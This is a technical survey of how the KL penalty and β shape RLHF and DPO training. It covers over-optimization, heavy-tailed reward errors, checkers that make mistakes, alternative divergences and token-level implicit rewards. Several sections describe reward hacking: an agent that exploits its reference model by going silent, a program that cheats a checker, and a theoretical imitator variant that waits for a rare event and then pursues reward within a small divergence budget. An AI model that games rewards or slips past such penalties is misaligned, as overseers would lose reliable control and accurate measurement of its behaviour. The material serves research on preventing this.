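If 88% of people prefer C to A, logit(p) is about 2, and the gap between the model's log-probability ratios for C and A ends up at about 2 nats when β = 1 and 20 nats when β = 0.1. With a larger β, the model moves less from the reference model, as in the KL-regularized objective.

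If each pair has one label and the network can fit every label, the loss has no minimum at any finite Δ, so where the model stops depends on the training. The gradient pushes Δ upward with magnitude β σ(−βΔ), which is β/2 at the start of training, when Δ = 0. A larger β therefore makes the initial push stronger, but the push fades at a smaller Δ, because σ(−βΔ) is close to zero once Δ is several times 1/β.

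Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, models the end of training as the point where the push falls below some tolerance τ, because of noise, a decaying learning rate or a limited number of steps. The gap at that point is log(β/τ − 1)/β. With a tolerance of 0.01, the two kinds of data give these gaps:

| β | Push at the start | Gap if 88% of many judges agree (nats) | Gap when training on one label stops (nats) |
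|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 20 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 40 | 28 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 100 | 0 |

In the last column, the gap grows as β falls to about 4.6τ, then shrinks to zero at β = 2τ. At or below 2τ, the initial push is too weak to move the model away from the reference.

Kruzhilov found this shape when training Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, on human preferences with plain gradient descent. The model's divergence from the reference was 0.54 nats per token at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at still smaller β the model hardly moved from the reference. The first gradient was proportional to β to within about 2% over a 20-fold range. Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale each weight's update by the size of its recent gradients, hide much of this effect, and with them it appeared only at very small β.

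Other published sweeps don't reach the point where the model stops moving. Liu, Liu and Cohan's 7-billion-parameter models performed best at β between 0.01 and 0.02. *GAW-PO* (2026) also reports the best results for standard DPO near 0.02, with performance dropping steeply below that and almost entirely lost at 0.002, near the value where Kruzhilov's models had moved furthest. The models and optimizers differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but the damage is more likely to come from too much movement than too little.

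The two effects of β also make the training loss a poor guide to what a model has learned, because the loss depends only on the product βΔ. Kruzhilov trained one model with β = 0.01 and another with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but one model had diverged about three times as far from the reference model, and their scores on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points.

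Kruzhilov's remedy divides the loss by β and subtracts a constant, which leaves the optimum unchanged. Every pair then starts with a push of 0.5, and β affects only how soon the push fades. In the limit of β = 0, the push never fades. Rafailov and colleagues used essentially that objective to train the model that kept repeating "when", and Kruzhilov's β = 0 runs were less stable than the others. All of these experiments used small models and trained only a small set of added weights, so the thresholds may differ for larger models.

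### A different β for each prompt

People's choices determine rewards only relative to q, the size of their errors, so the β in the DPO loss is the KL coefficient divided by q. Ordinary DPO uses the same β for every pair, whether the question is about a dangerous instruction or a matter of style. *SP^2DPO* sets a separate β for each pair based on a language model's assessment of it.

Khorasani and colleagues instead learn a scale q for each prompt and combine it with a margin m for how strongly a person preferred the winner. They tested βΔ/q − m, which divides only the implicit reward gap βΔ by q, and (βΔ − m)/q, which divides the margin by q as well.

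With β = 0.1, a margin of 1 and a prompt with q = 2, the loss in the first version pushes hardest until Δ reaches 20 nats, as if β were 0.05 on this prompt. In the second version, that point stays at 10 nats for any q. The second version thus separates two effects that a single β combines, since the margin and β set how far the model should move and q sets how sharply the loss responds.

Khorasani and colleagues split the prompts into five groups and trained five auxiliary models, each on four of the groups. They measured every pair with the auxiliary model that had not trained on its prompt, fitted q to those measurements, and froze q before training the final model. They did this because a model can fit its training labels, so learning q from the final model's own errors would be circular. The fitted scale also reflects the auxiliary models' mistakes, and differences in response length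 alone can make two prompts appear to need different scales.

Their best method uses the second version and divides each log ratio by the response's length. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it beat matched DPO in 68% of comparisons on 400 prompts and 65% on 800, with a reward model as the judge, and its answers to those prompts were shorter on average. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, its length-corrected score was 21.6%, against 16.4% for DPO. Because the method changes the margin, the scale and the treatment of length at once, these results don't show how much the learned scale contributes.

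### Changing β after training

If the tuned model has reached its target, a developer who wants a different β doesn't need the reward or another training run. The log ratio of the target at β is r/β minus a constant. Multiplying it by β/β′ gives r/β′ minus another constant, which is the log ratio of the target at β′. In terms of probabilities,

π_β′ ∝ π_ref^(1 − β/β′) · π_β^(β/β′).

In the example, going from β = 1 to β′ = 0.5 means squaring each tuned probability and dividing by the reference probability. This gives 0.229, 0.604 and 0.892, which sum to 1.725. Dividing by that sum gives 0.133, 0.350 and 0.517, which matches the table for β = 0.5.

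*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity to generate text. Summing the formula over all responses is infeasible, so the method applies it one token at a time. At each step, both models score every possible next token. The method weights the tuned model's scores by λ = β/β′ and the reference model's by 1 − λ, adds them, and samples the next token from the result. A λ between 0 and 1 mixes the two models, and a λ above 1 goes beyond the tuned model in the direction of fine-tuning.

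Doing this token by token is only approximate, because the right probability for a token depends on how the response is likely to continue, which also changes with β. Suppose that under the reference model, an answer opens with "Imagine" or "Because" with probability 0.5 each. "Imagine" is followed equally often by an excellent comparison (reward 2) or a confusing one (reward 0), while "Because" is followed by a plain explanation (reward 1). The target opens with "Imagine" 61% of the time at β = 1 and 79% at β = 0.5, but applying the formula to the first token of the β = 1 model gives only 70%. The estimate is too low because the β = 1 model's first-token probabilities reflect a 12% chance of following "Imagine" with the confusing comparison. At β = 0.5 that chance is only 2%, which makes "Imagine" a better opening. The formula is exact for the last token because nothing follows it.

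To see how much this matters, Liu, Guo and colleagues compared the method with models retrained at each β. They first trained a small model to summarize news with an artificial reward that depended only on length. The method and the retrained models earned similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar lengths. They then trained a larger model to summarize Reddit posts at β = 0.1 and used the method to imitate values from 0.2 down to 0.01. An automated judge compared summaries of 1,000 posts, and the results for the two approaches agreed well, even for λ above 1. In both cases, a β smaller than the original would have been better. These comparisons measure only average quality, and two models can win equally often with quite different distributions over summaries.

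Raising λ too far degrades the output. When asked how to make a fake credit card, a chat model trained with DPO gave instructions at λ = 0 and a strong warning at λ = 1, but its text started to break down at λ = 10. Another test had a model rewrite arguments for and against a policy without adding anything. It invented less at λ = 2 than at very low values, but at λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and added stray characters. Neither test included retrained models for comparison, so the failures could come from the approximation or from flaws in the reward, which a very small β would exaggerate even in a retrained model.

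Generating text this way takes twice the time and memory because both models have to run. Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest using this method to find a good β and then training one model at that value.

### Repeated rounds with a moving reference

A developer can reduce the effective β without changing the coefficient, by training in rounds and replacing the reference model each time. Each round multiplies the current model's probabilities by exp(r/β), so after T rounds the total is

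log π_T = log π_ref + r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂ + … + r_T/β_T − constant.

If all T rounds use the same reward and β, the result is the target for a single round with coefficient β/T. In the example, a second round at β = 1 starts from 0.400, 0.389 and 0.211 and ends at 0.133, 0.350 and 0.517, which is the target for β = 0.5. Ten rounds lead to the target for β = 0.1, which almost always gives C.

Developers who watch only the divergence within each round can miss how far a model has moved from the original. The two rounds in the example have divergences of 0.25 and 0.28 nats, but the final model is 1.11 nats from the original. The log ratio between the final model and the previous round's model gives the last round's reward, while the log ratio between the final model and the original gives the sum of each round's reward divided by that round's β. The second ratio therefore still includes a reward that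 a developer used once and abandoned.

The reference is often reset between rounds of training. *Safe RLHF* (2023) uses the model from the first round of RLHF as the reference for the second, and *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) describes resetting the reference to each round's starting model as usual when training alternates with collecting new preferences. The alternative is to keep the original reference while drawing new data from the latest model. *Towards Full Delegation* (2024) compares the two approaches for travel-planning agents trained with DPO. With a fixed reference, all rounds share one penalty, so new data can improve the reward estimate but does not lower the effective β.

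Some methods move the reference gradually. Roitman describes one, TR-DPO, which periodically blends the current model into the reference, and recommends it when the penalty seems to have stopped progress. Progress resumes because the blending effectively lowers β. If the reference keeps catching up with the model, the penalty limits how fast the model changes but not how far, and the log ratio no longer reflects a fixed target.

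### Recipes with and without the penalty

Many recent training runs reward answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. The usual method is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which draws several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Lambert notes that developers use the KL penalty here too, and *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) describes the penalty as part of GRPO's standard objective.

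Recent reports differ on whether to keep a frozen reference model. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to assist with peer review, keeps one and sets β to 0.1 to prevent over-optimization. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the GRPO baseline instead penalizes divergence from a recent snapshot of the model itself, with a coefficient of 0.04. Without that penalty, the baseline's error grew during training when the reward came only at the end of each attempt. The paper's language-model experiments on grade-school math used a coefficient of 0.001.

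*Aryabhata 2* (2026), on training a model for science and math problems, drops both the penalty and the reference model because the two models did not fit in the memory of the two graphics processors available. The developers relied on clipping, which limits how far each update can change the model. The OLMo run in the lecture that accompanies Lambert's book also had β = 0. All of these runs are small by the standards of the largest companies, so they show that some developers keep the penalty and others drop it, but not which choice is more common in the best-known chatbots. Lambert reports that most implementations of RLHF with a learned reward model still include the penalty.

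Even in runs that keep the penalty, the listed coefficient may not be the β of the formula. Standard RLHF subtracts the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss separately. GRPO also commonly divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which rescales the reward but not the penalty. For a reward of 1 or 0, a coefficient of 0.04 then acts like a β of 0.02 when half the answers are correct (standard deviation 0.5) and 0.004 when 99% are (standard deviation about 0.1). The penalty is therefore weaker relative to the reward on prompts the model has nearly mastered, and an implicit reward computed with β = 0.04 would be on the wrong scale for each prompt.

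At β = 0, multiplying the log ratio by β gives zero for every response, so the implicit reward contains no information. A run that reached the optimum would always give C, so the log ratio of C would be log(1/0.05) ≈ 3.0 nats and those of A and B would be minus infinity. Real runs stop earlier, with finite log ratios. Early stopping acts as an implicit KL penalty, as Korbak argued, but according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) the exact formula probably doesn't carry over.

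The example shows why it may not. Suppose the model has one adjustable score per answer and chooses answers with probability proportional to the exponential of the score. A small step of ordinary gradient ascent on the average reward changes each score in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. From the reference model, the changes are proportional to −0.245 for A, 0.163 for B and 0.083 for C. B gains more than C because the reference model gives it five times as often. If training stopped there, the log ratios would rank B above C, although C has twice the reward. With a penalty, training to convergence corrects this, because the optimum doesn't depend on the path.

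If each step is itself a small KL-penalized update from the current model, the changes are proportional to the reward minus its average, −0.35, 0.65 and 1.65, and the rounds add up as before. The log ratio relative to the original model then recovers the reward, on a scale that depends on the length of the run. Clipped updates like those in GRPO don't generally have this property. After a run without a penalty, the log ratio still shows which responses training made more or less likely, but to read it as a reward we would need to know what updates the optimizer made.

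## How far the reference model protects against a wrong reward

A learned reward always contains errors, and developers rely on the KL penalty to limit the damage. How well the penalty works depends largely on how often the reference model generates the responses that the reward model scores too highly.

Suppose that one in twenty answers about why the sky is blue is a fluent explanation that falsely claims the sky reflects the sea. These answers belong to B, whose share of 0.25 splits into 0.20 accurate and 0.05 false. The reward model fails to detect the error and gives the false explanation a reward of 2, the same as C. With β = 1, the target gives the false explanation a probability of 19%. With β = 0.1, it splits nearly all its probability evenly between the false explanation and C. The penalty doesn't favor C over the false explanation, because both are equally likely under the reference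 model. *GARDO* (2025) describes the same failure in image generators, where the worse of two equally likely outputs becomes more likely than the other if the reward model scores it higher.

The log ratios would also show the false explanation tied with C. The implicit reward recovers the reward used in training, including its mistakes.

### Rare responses with inflated scores

The KL penalty works better against responses that the reference model almost never writes. If a string of nonsense has a reference probability of one in a billion (a natural log-probability of −20.7) and every other response has a reward of about zero, the string gets half of the target distribution's probability when its reward reaches 20.7β. That is 20.7 points at β = 1 but only 2.1 at β = 0.1.

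The string's probability changes abruptly around that threshold. At β = 0.1, a reward of 1.6 gives the string less than 1% of the probability, and a reward of 2.6 gives it more than 99%. An error of 20 points corresponds to preference odds of hundreds of millions to one, but an error of 2.1 points corresponds to a preference of only 89%.

### What a divergence budget allows

Some developers fix the divergence instead of β, as Ziegler and colleagues did with targets of 6 and 10 nats. Raising the probability of an event from q to p requires a divergence of at least

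p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

Suppose the reference model produces an event with probability q = e⁻²⁰, about one in 485 million. If the tuned model produces it with probability p, the KL divergence is at least 20p minus a term no larger than 0.69 nats. A KL limit of 10 nats therefore allows the event about 53% of the time, and a limit of 6 nats allows it about 33% of the time. The penalty is roughly proportional to how often the tuned model produces the event, so a limit of half the event's surprise, −log q, allows it about half the time.

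In a long response, the tuned model can differ substantially from the reference model even when the average KL divergence per token is small. Ten nats over 500 tokens averages only 0.02 nats per token, but the tuned model can concentrate all ten in a few early tokens that determine the rest of the response.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) observed this in an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They fine-tuned an agent to play a teacher in a 256-token chat, with the original Mixtral playing the student. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for the reply's positivity, scored by a small sentiment model. They first tried a fixed penalty on divergence from Mixtral, but the agent either ignored it after finding a high-reward strategy or never learned anything. They then built a network that could not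 exceed a given total divergence from Mixtral.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. Later silences used little, because Mixtral tends to continue a pattern already in the transcript. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it shifted toward silence but could not always produce it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, judging pairs of transcripts, preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

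When chats were longer but the total budget was the same, the 10-nat agent gave empty replies about as often as in shorter chats and the 20-nat agent gave them more often, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence, not the average per token. The reward in this experiment could not exceed 1, so the failure occurred without extreme scores.

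### A reference model that only imitates people

A KL divergence of 10 nats can make a behavior routine only if the reference model, here Mixtral, produces it in at least about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in real conversations keep answering a student with silence even that often. If they are right, Mixtral overestimates how often people do this, and the agent exploited the overestimate.

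Their general argument is that a reference model learns by imitation, which minimizes the divergence between people and the model, averaged over what people do. This strongly penalizes a model that gives low probability to something people often do, but hardly penalizes one that gives a little probability to something they never do. Suppose people never take a certain action and the model takes it once in a thousand times. This adds only 0.001 nats to the divergence that imitation training minimizes. A tuned model could then take the action every time and diverge from the reference model by only 6.9 nats, although its divergence from people would be infinite.

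Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealized imitator, which mixes the predictions of all possible computer programs and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that imitates people well, there is a variant that behaves identically until an unprecedented event and then pursues reward. If describing the event, the reward and a search procedure takes Δ extra bits, the variant starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Past data can't lower that ratio, because both programs made the same predictions. A tuned model can therefore wait for the event and switch to pursuing reward while its KL divergence from the imitator stays at or below about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

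The bound doesn't depend on how much human data the imitator has seen. With more data, the simplest event that hasn't happened yet takes longer to describe, but this length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Nobody can build this imitator, and the experiment supports only part of the argument. It shows that an agent can redirect an imitative model toward a simple behavior that people rarely show, with only a small KL divergence from that model. The theorem is alarming only if the behavior with the highest reward is usually simple, which the experiment doesn't show. Cohen and colleagues consider today's reference models and training methods too weak to show the full failure.

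### Errors with heavy tails

A very large reward error can also outweigh the penalty. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value rises. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the rewards of the reference model's responses are heavy-tailed, some tuned model has an arbitrarily high average reward and a divergence from the reference model arbitrarily close to zero.

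The construction raises the total probability of responses that score above a high threshold t to c/t. These responses score at least t, so this adds about c or more to the average reward. The divergence is roughly c/t times the log of the factor by which their probability rises. The table shows the divergence for c = 10 when the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) and when it is e⁻ᵗ (light-tailed).

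| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | Divergence, heavy tail (nats) | Divergence, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the divergence needed for the ten-point gain in reward falls almost to zero as the threshold rises, but with a light tail it doesn't shrink. If the extreme scores are errors, the tuned model may be no more useful than the reference model despite its high reward. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

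The target distribution doesn't exist in this case, because Z is infinite at every β. A real model with a length limit has finitely many responses, so Z is finite and the tails aren't heavy in the strict sense. But a few absurdly high scores can still dominate Z.

The penalty works much better when the reward's errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if these errors are also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then average true quality grows without bound as β approaches zero.

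They then checked two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. When the larger model scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the scores were close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. Scores for random token sequences also looked light-tailed, although the evidence for the larger model was ambiguous. A search for sequences that the larger model overrates found one that scored 1.9 points above average, but its log-probability under the Llama model was −1,340. Writing it 1% of the time would raise the KL divergence by about 13.4 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02 points. The target distribution therefore gives it almost no probability unless β is below about 1.9/1,340, or 0.0014. The penalty works best in cases like this, where the overrated response is extremely improbable under the reference model.

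The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so worse ones may exist. The independence assumption is also doubtful, and light-tailed errors are not enough without it. Suppose quality is normally distributed, and the reward model makes errors only on responses within one standard deviation of average quality, with twice the spread of quality. Those responses then get nearly all of the highest scores, so selecting for ever higher scores can't raise quality beyond one standard deviation above average.

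### Over-optimization in experiments

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how true quality changes as a model optimizes an imperfect reward. Asking people to judge every version would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labeled by the large one. They then optimized language models against the small reward models and scored the results with the large one.

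The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. The large model's score fitted d(a − bd) when the researchers picked the best of n samples and d(a − b log d) when they used reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and the constants a and b depend on the reward model. The first curve returns to zero at four times the KL divergence where it peaks, and the second at about 7.4 times. Larger reward models and more data gave higher scores from the large model. Language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

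Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. At any given divergence, the true score was the same with or without the penalty, so it worked like stopping training early. But the penalty raised the score from the small reward model at that divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. This fits the earlier result that target distributions gain the most reward for their divergence, since that reward is the one with errors. Gao and colleagues caution that the finding may depend on their training settings.

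DPO also over-optimizes, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested this in models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarize Reddit posts with DPO and two related losses at seven values of β. As divergence from the reference model grew, GPT-4's preference for the summaries rose and then fell, and the formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Runs with weak constraints often did best after only a quarter of the training data. IPO, one of the other losses, aims for a fixed gap between the two responses and over-optimized less. Correcting for summary length did not remove the over-optimization.

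Rafailov and colleagues trace it to responses that are missing from the data. In the blue-sky example, suppose the data only compares A with B, and people split evenly. Any model that keeps the reference odds of 2.8 to 1 between A and B then minimizes the DPO loss, whether C's share is 5% or 99%. The KL penalty would rise if C's share jumped, because it averages over the tuned model's own responses, while the DPO loss computes log ratios only for responses in the data.

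*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of data collection and training to measure how much collecting more data helps. Over-optimization shrank with each round, but the improvement leveled off after about three rounds and some over-optimization remained. Restarting each round from the base model was the most robust choice, though it left less room to optimize.

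Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how large a divergence budget a set of comparisons can support. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. After M comparisons, a tuned model with a budget of K nats can gain at most

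σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Divergence from the reference model beyond log(1 + 2pM) nats can't add true reward, where M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons, this limit is 13.3 nats if every response is relevant to every prompt, and 6.4 nats if one in a thousand is. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by about 2.3 nats.

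One test of the dependence on data used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best true reward followed the square root of log M closely (R² = 0.992 for the smallest reward model), and much better than it followed M or the square root of M. Log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990. The result also held when samples were reweighted by exp(r/β), as in the target distribution. No language models were trained against the rewards, so the bound on divergence remains mostly a theoretical guide.

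*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI agents whose objectives reward outcomes. Under fairly natural conditions, nearly any such objective leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, but limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still gives valuable results.

### Checkers that make mistakes

When a program checks the answers, the reward is usually 1 or 0, so no score is extreme, but the checker may accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes GRPO under such errors. The outcome depends on J, the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Without a penalty, training converges to only correct answers if J is positive and only wrong answers if J is negative.

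Any positive β replaces these extremes with a stable mixture. The tuned model makes fewer mistakes than the reference model if J is positive, equally many if J is zero, and more if J is negative. The penalty prevents total collapse, but with a negative J the tuned model may still be nearly useless, because its share of wrong answers approaches 100% as β approaches zero. The target distribution follows the same pattern, since its formula multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by exp(−J/β). If the reference model is right half the time and J = −0.1, the target is wrong 73% of the time at β = 0.1 and 92% at β = 0.04.

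Rad and colleagues tested the role of J by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted checks. The model solved 12.8% of held-out problems on the first attempt before training, 20.8% after training with a perfect checker, and 0.16% after training with J = −0.1. With J = 0.3, it solved 16.0% when all the errors were rejections of correct answers and 14.6% when they were all acceptances of wrong ones. These runs used β = 0, so the stable mixture remains a theoretical prediction.

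A checker that is informative on average can also fail on a particular cheat. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct programs but always accepts the cheat. At β = 0.04, the odds of the cheat relative to a correct program rise by a factor of exp(0.1/0.04), or about 12. If the reference model produces the cheat once for every 50 correct programs, the target produces it about once for every four.

### Other penalties

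The KL divergence averages the log of π/π_ref, so a huge ratio on a rare response contributes little. The *Rényi divergence* of order α averages the ratio raised to the power α − 1, takes the log, and divides by α − 1. For the heavy-tailed rows in the table above, the order-2 Rényi divergence is 9.2, 11.5 and 18.4 nats, while the KL divergence is 1.06, 0.15 and 0.0003. A penalty based on the order-2 divergence is therefore much larger for a policy that concentrates on rare extremes.

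Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that a limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the gain in reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on rewards made heavy-tailed by raising the scores to powers of 6 to 10. The score from a stronger, separate reward model rose and then collapsed with the KL penalty, but leveled off with Rényi penalties. They found a similar contrast when they trained a model to search for token sequences that fool a reward model. Such attacks can produce nonsense with abnormally high scores, so heavy-tailed errors may sometimes arise without being introduced artificially.

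The comparison mixes the effect of the divergence with the effect of penalty strength. All the runs used β = 1, and the Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than the KL divergence between the same models, so the Rényi runs also had a stronger penalty.

A different penalty also changes how to infer a reward from two models. With order 2, the optimum is proportional to π_ref times the amount by which the reward exceeds a threshold, and responses below the threshold get probability zero. If the threshold in the blue-sky example is −1, the ratios π/π_ref are 0.74, 1.48 and 2.22, which rise in equal steps, as the rewards do. Their logs are −0.30, 0.39 and 0.80, so someone who assumed a KL penalty would conclude that C beats B by less than B beats A.

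*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the closely related chi-squared divergence instead of KL, measured over the situations and actions that an agent encounters. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the strength of the penalty as σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the imperfect reward and ρ is its correlation with the true reward under the reference policy. The strength is 0.8σ at a correlation of 0.6 and 0.31σ at 0.95. The penalized objective is a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, which KL-regularized training doesn't provide. This objective often outperformed KL regularization in test environments designed to elicit reward hacking. However, the developer has to estimate ρ.

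Other methods replace or drop the KL penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes drift in the reward model's internal representation of responses, which leaves the tuned model freer to change its wording. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training toward solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect, because reward models tend to be more accurate there, and reports better results than a KL penalty on several tasks. In image generation, *iADD* (2026) found that a KL penalty reduced exploitation of the reward but performed worse than its own method, which has no KL penalty.

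Cohen and colleagues would keep the KL divergence and replace the reference model. They show that limiting total variation distance, which adds up absolute differences in probability, is worse, because only the highest-reward actions gain probability, even if the reference model copies people perfectly. Their proposed reference model gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the human demonstrators gives it, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, an action that the demonstrators would never take then gets probability zero, so no finite reward can make the fine-tuned model take it. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference model at a useful scale.

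## What the ratio means token by token

The teacher agent of Cohen and colleagues spent much of its divergence budget on its first few silences. We can locate the spending because a language model writes one token at a time. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so its log ratio is a sum:

log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = Σ log[π(y_t|x, y_<t)/π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t)],

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is the text before it. It is tempting to read each term, times β, as the reward for its token. At the optimum it is instead the change in the response's prospects when the model adds that token.

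### Soft values and soft advantages

The *soft value* of an unfinished response h measures those prospects:

V(h) = β log E_ref[exp(r/β) | h].

The average is over all the ways the reference model might finish h. Before the first token, V is β log Z, the soft value of the prompt. After the last token, there is nothing left to average over, so V equals the reward.

The probability that the target distribution starts with h is the sum of π_ref exp(r/β)/Z over all responses that start with h, which comes to π_ref(h) exp(V(h)/β)/Z. To get the probability of a next token a, we divide the same expression for h followed by a, written ha, by the expression for h:

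π*(a|h) = π_ref(a|h) exp((V(ha) − V(h))/β).

Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

β log[π*(a|h)/π_ref(a|h)] = V(ha) − V(h).

In reinforcement learning, the *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the average action in the same situation. The difference on the right is a *soft advantage*, because the soft value gives extra weight to high rewards.

In the blue-sky example, let A consist of a single token, and let B and C share a first token, S, and differ in their second. With β = 1, the numbers are:

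| Token | π_ref | π* | Soft value before | Soft value after | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's only token | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.559 | 0 | −0.559 |
| S, which starts B and C | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.559 | 1.252 | 0.693 |
| B's second token | 0.833 | 0.648 | 1.252 | 1 | −0.252 |
| C's second token | 0.167 | 0.352 | 1.252 | 2 | 0.748 |

The log ratios of B's two tokens add up to 0.441 and those of C's to 1.441, the same totals as before. When we add the differences along a response, every soft value except the last and the first cancels, which leaves r − β log Z.

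B's second token has a negative score, although B's reward of 1 is above the average reward of both the reference model (0.35) and the tuned model (0.81). The score is negative because the token rules out C, which has a higher reward and was still possible after S. The score also depends on the reference model's probabilities after S. The reference model follows S with B five times as often as with C. If those frequencies were swapped, B's second token would score −0.889 for the same text and reward.

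The scores also don't show when a reward arrived. Suppose S itself earned one point and C's second token earned another, instead of each finished answer earning its whole reward at the end. Each answer's total would be the same, so the target distribution and all four log ratios would not change. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the general formula, in which β times a token's log ratio equals the token's own reward plus the soft value after it, minus the soft value before it. For S in the altered example, that is 1 + 0.252 − 0.559 = 0.693.

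The free constant for each prompt thus becomes a free number, called a potential, for each unfinished response, as in inverse reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues show that token rewards that differ only in these potentials also predict the same choices between finished responses. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) extracts rewards from examples of good text using a version of the identity that has no reference model.

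### Credit within an answer

DPO trains on comparisons of whole responses, but Rafailov and colleagues found signs that it can learn which words make a response worse. They trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and scored the tokens of two summaries of a post about a job interview. One summary was correct. In the other, they had changed the salary offer from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position. Both errors stood out in the scores, which changed little elsewhere. The result is qualitative and rests on a few examples, and the researchers call for larger studies.

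The DPO loss alone does not determine how a response's total divides among its tokens. If the only comparisons are between C and A, the model can fit the two-nat gap between their log ratios exactly in different ways. It can give B no probability, so that S scores 0.14 and C's second token 1.79, or keep the reference odds between B and C, so that S scores 0.93 and C's second token zero. Data on B would determine the division in this toy example, but in real data it depends on how the network generalizes from other prompts. *TokenRatio* similarly criticizes methods that split a whole-response comparison across positions, and proposes a loss built on preferences between possible next tokens.

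The identity also implies that an optimal DPO model's most probable response is the one with the highest effective reward, r + β log π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues used beam search, which extends several promising partial responses in parallel, to find high-probability responses. With five beams, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the data set's preferred ones 10–15% more often than without the search. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. In the blue-sky example at β = 1, the same search would return A, the worst answer.

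### Scoring steps without step labels

Checking the final answer to a math problem is easy, but it doesn't show which step went wrong. A *process reward model*, whose training labels are expensive, scores every step. Math-Shepherd automates the labeling by sampling several continuations from each step and checking how many reach the right answer. A ten-step solution with eight continuations per step requires 80 samples.

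Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train a reward model only on whether the final answer is right, and write its reward as β log(π/π_ref). They prove that the sum of the token scores up to any point is the soft value of the final implicit reward. The proof relies on the probabilities of all continuations under π adding up to one.

This holds for any two language models, since every model is optimal for its own log ratio, and it doesn't show whether the implicit reward tracks correctness. The scores are soft advantages of the reward used in training only if the tuned model is at the exact optimum.

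Yuan and colleagues also prove that the soft value lies between the average reward over continuations and the maximum. After S in the example, the average is 1.167, the soft value is 1.252, and the maximum is 2. They argue that labels based on the average are too low for steps that a weak model can't finish, while labels based on the maximum are too high for any step from which one lucky continuation succeeds. A value in between might avoid both errors, depending on β.

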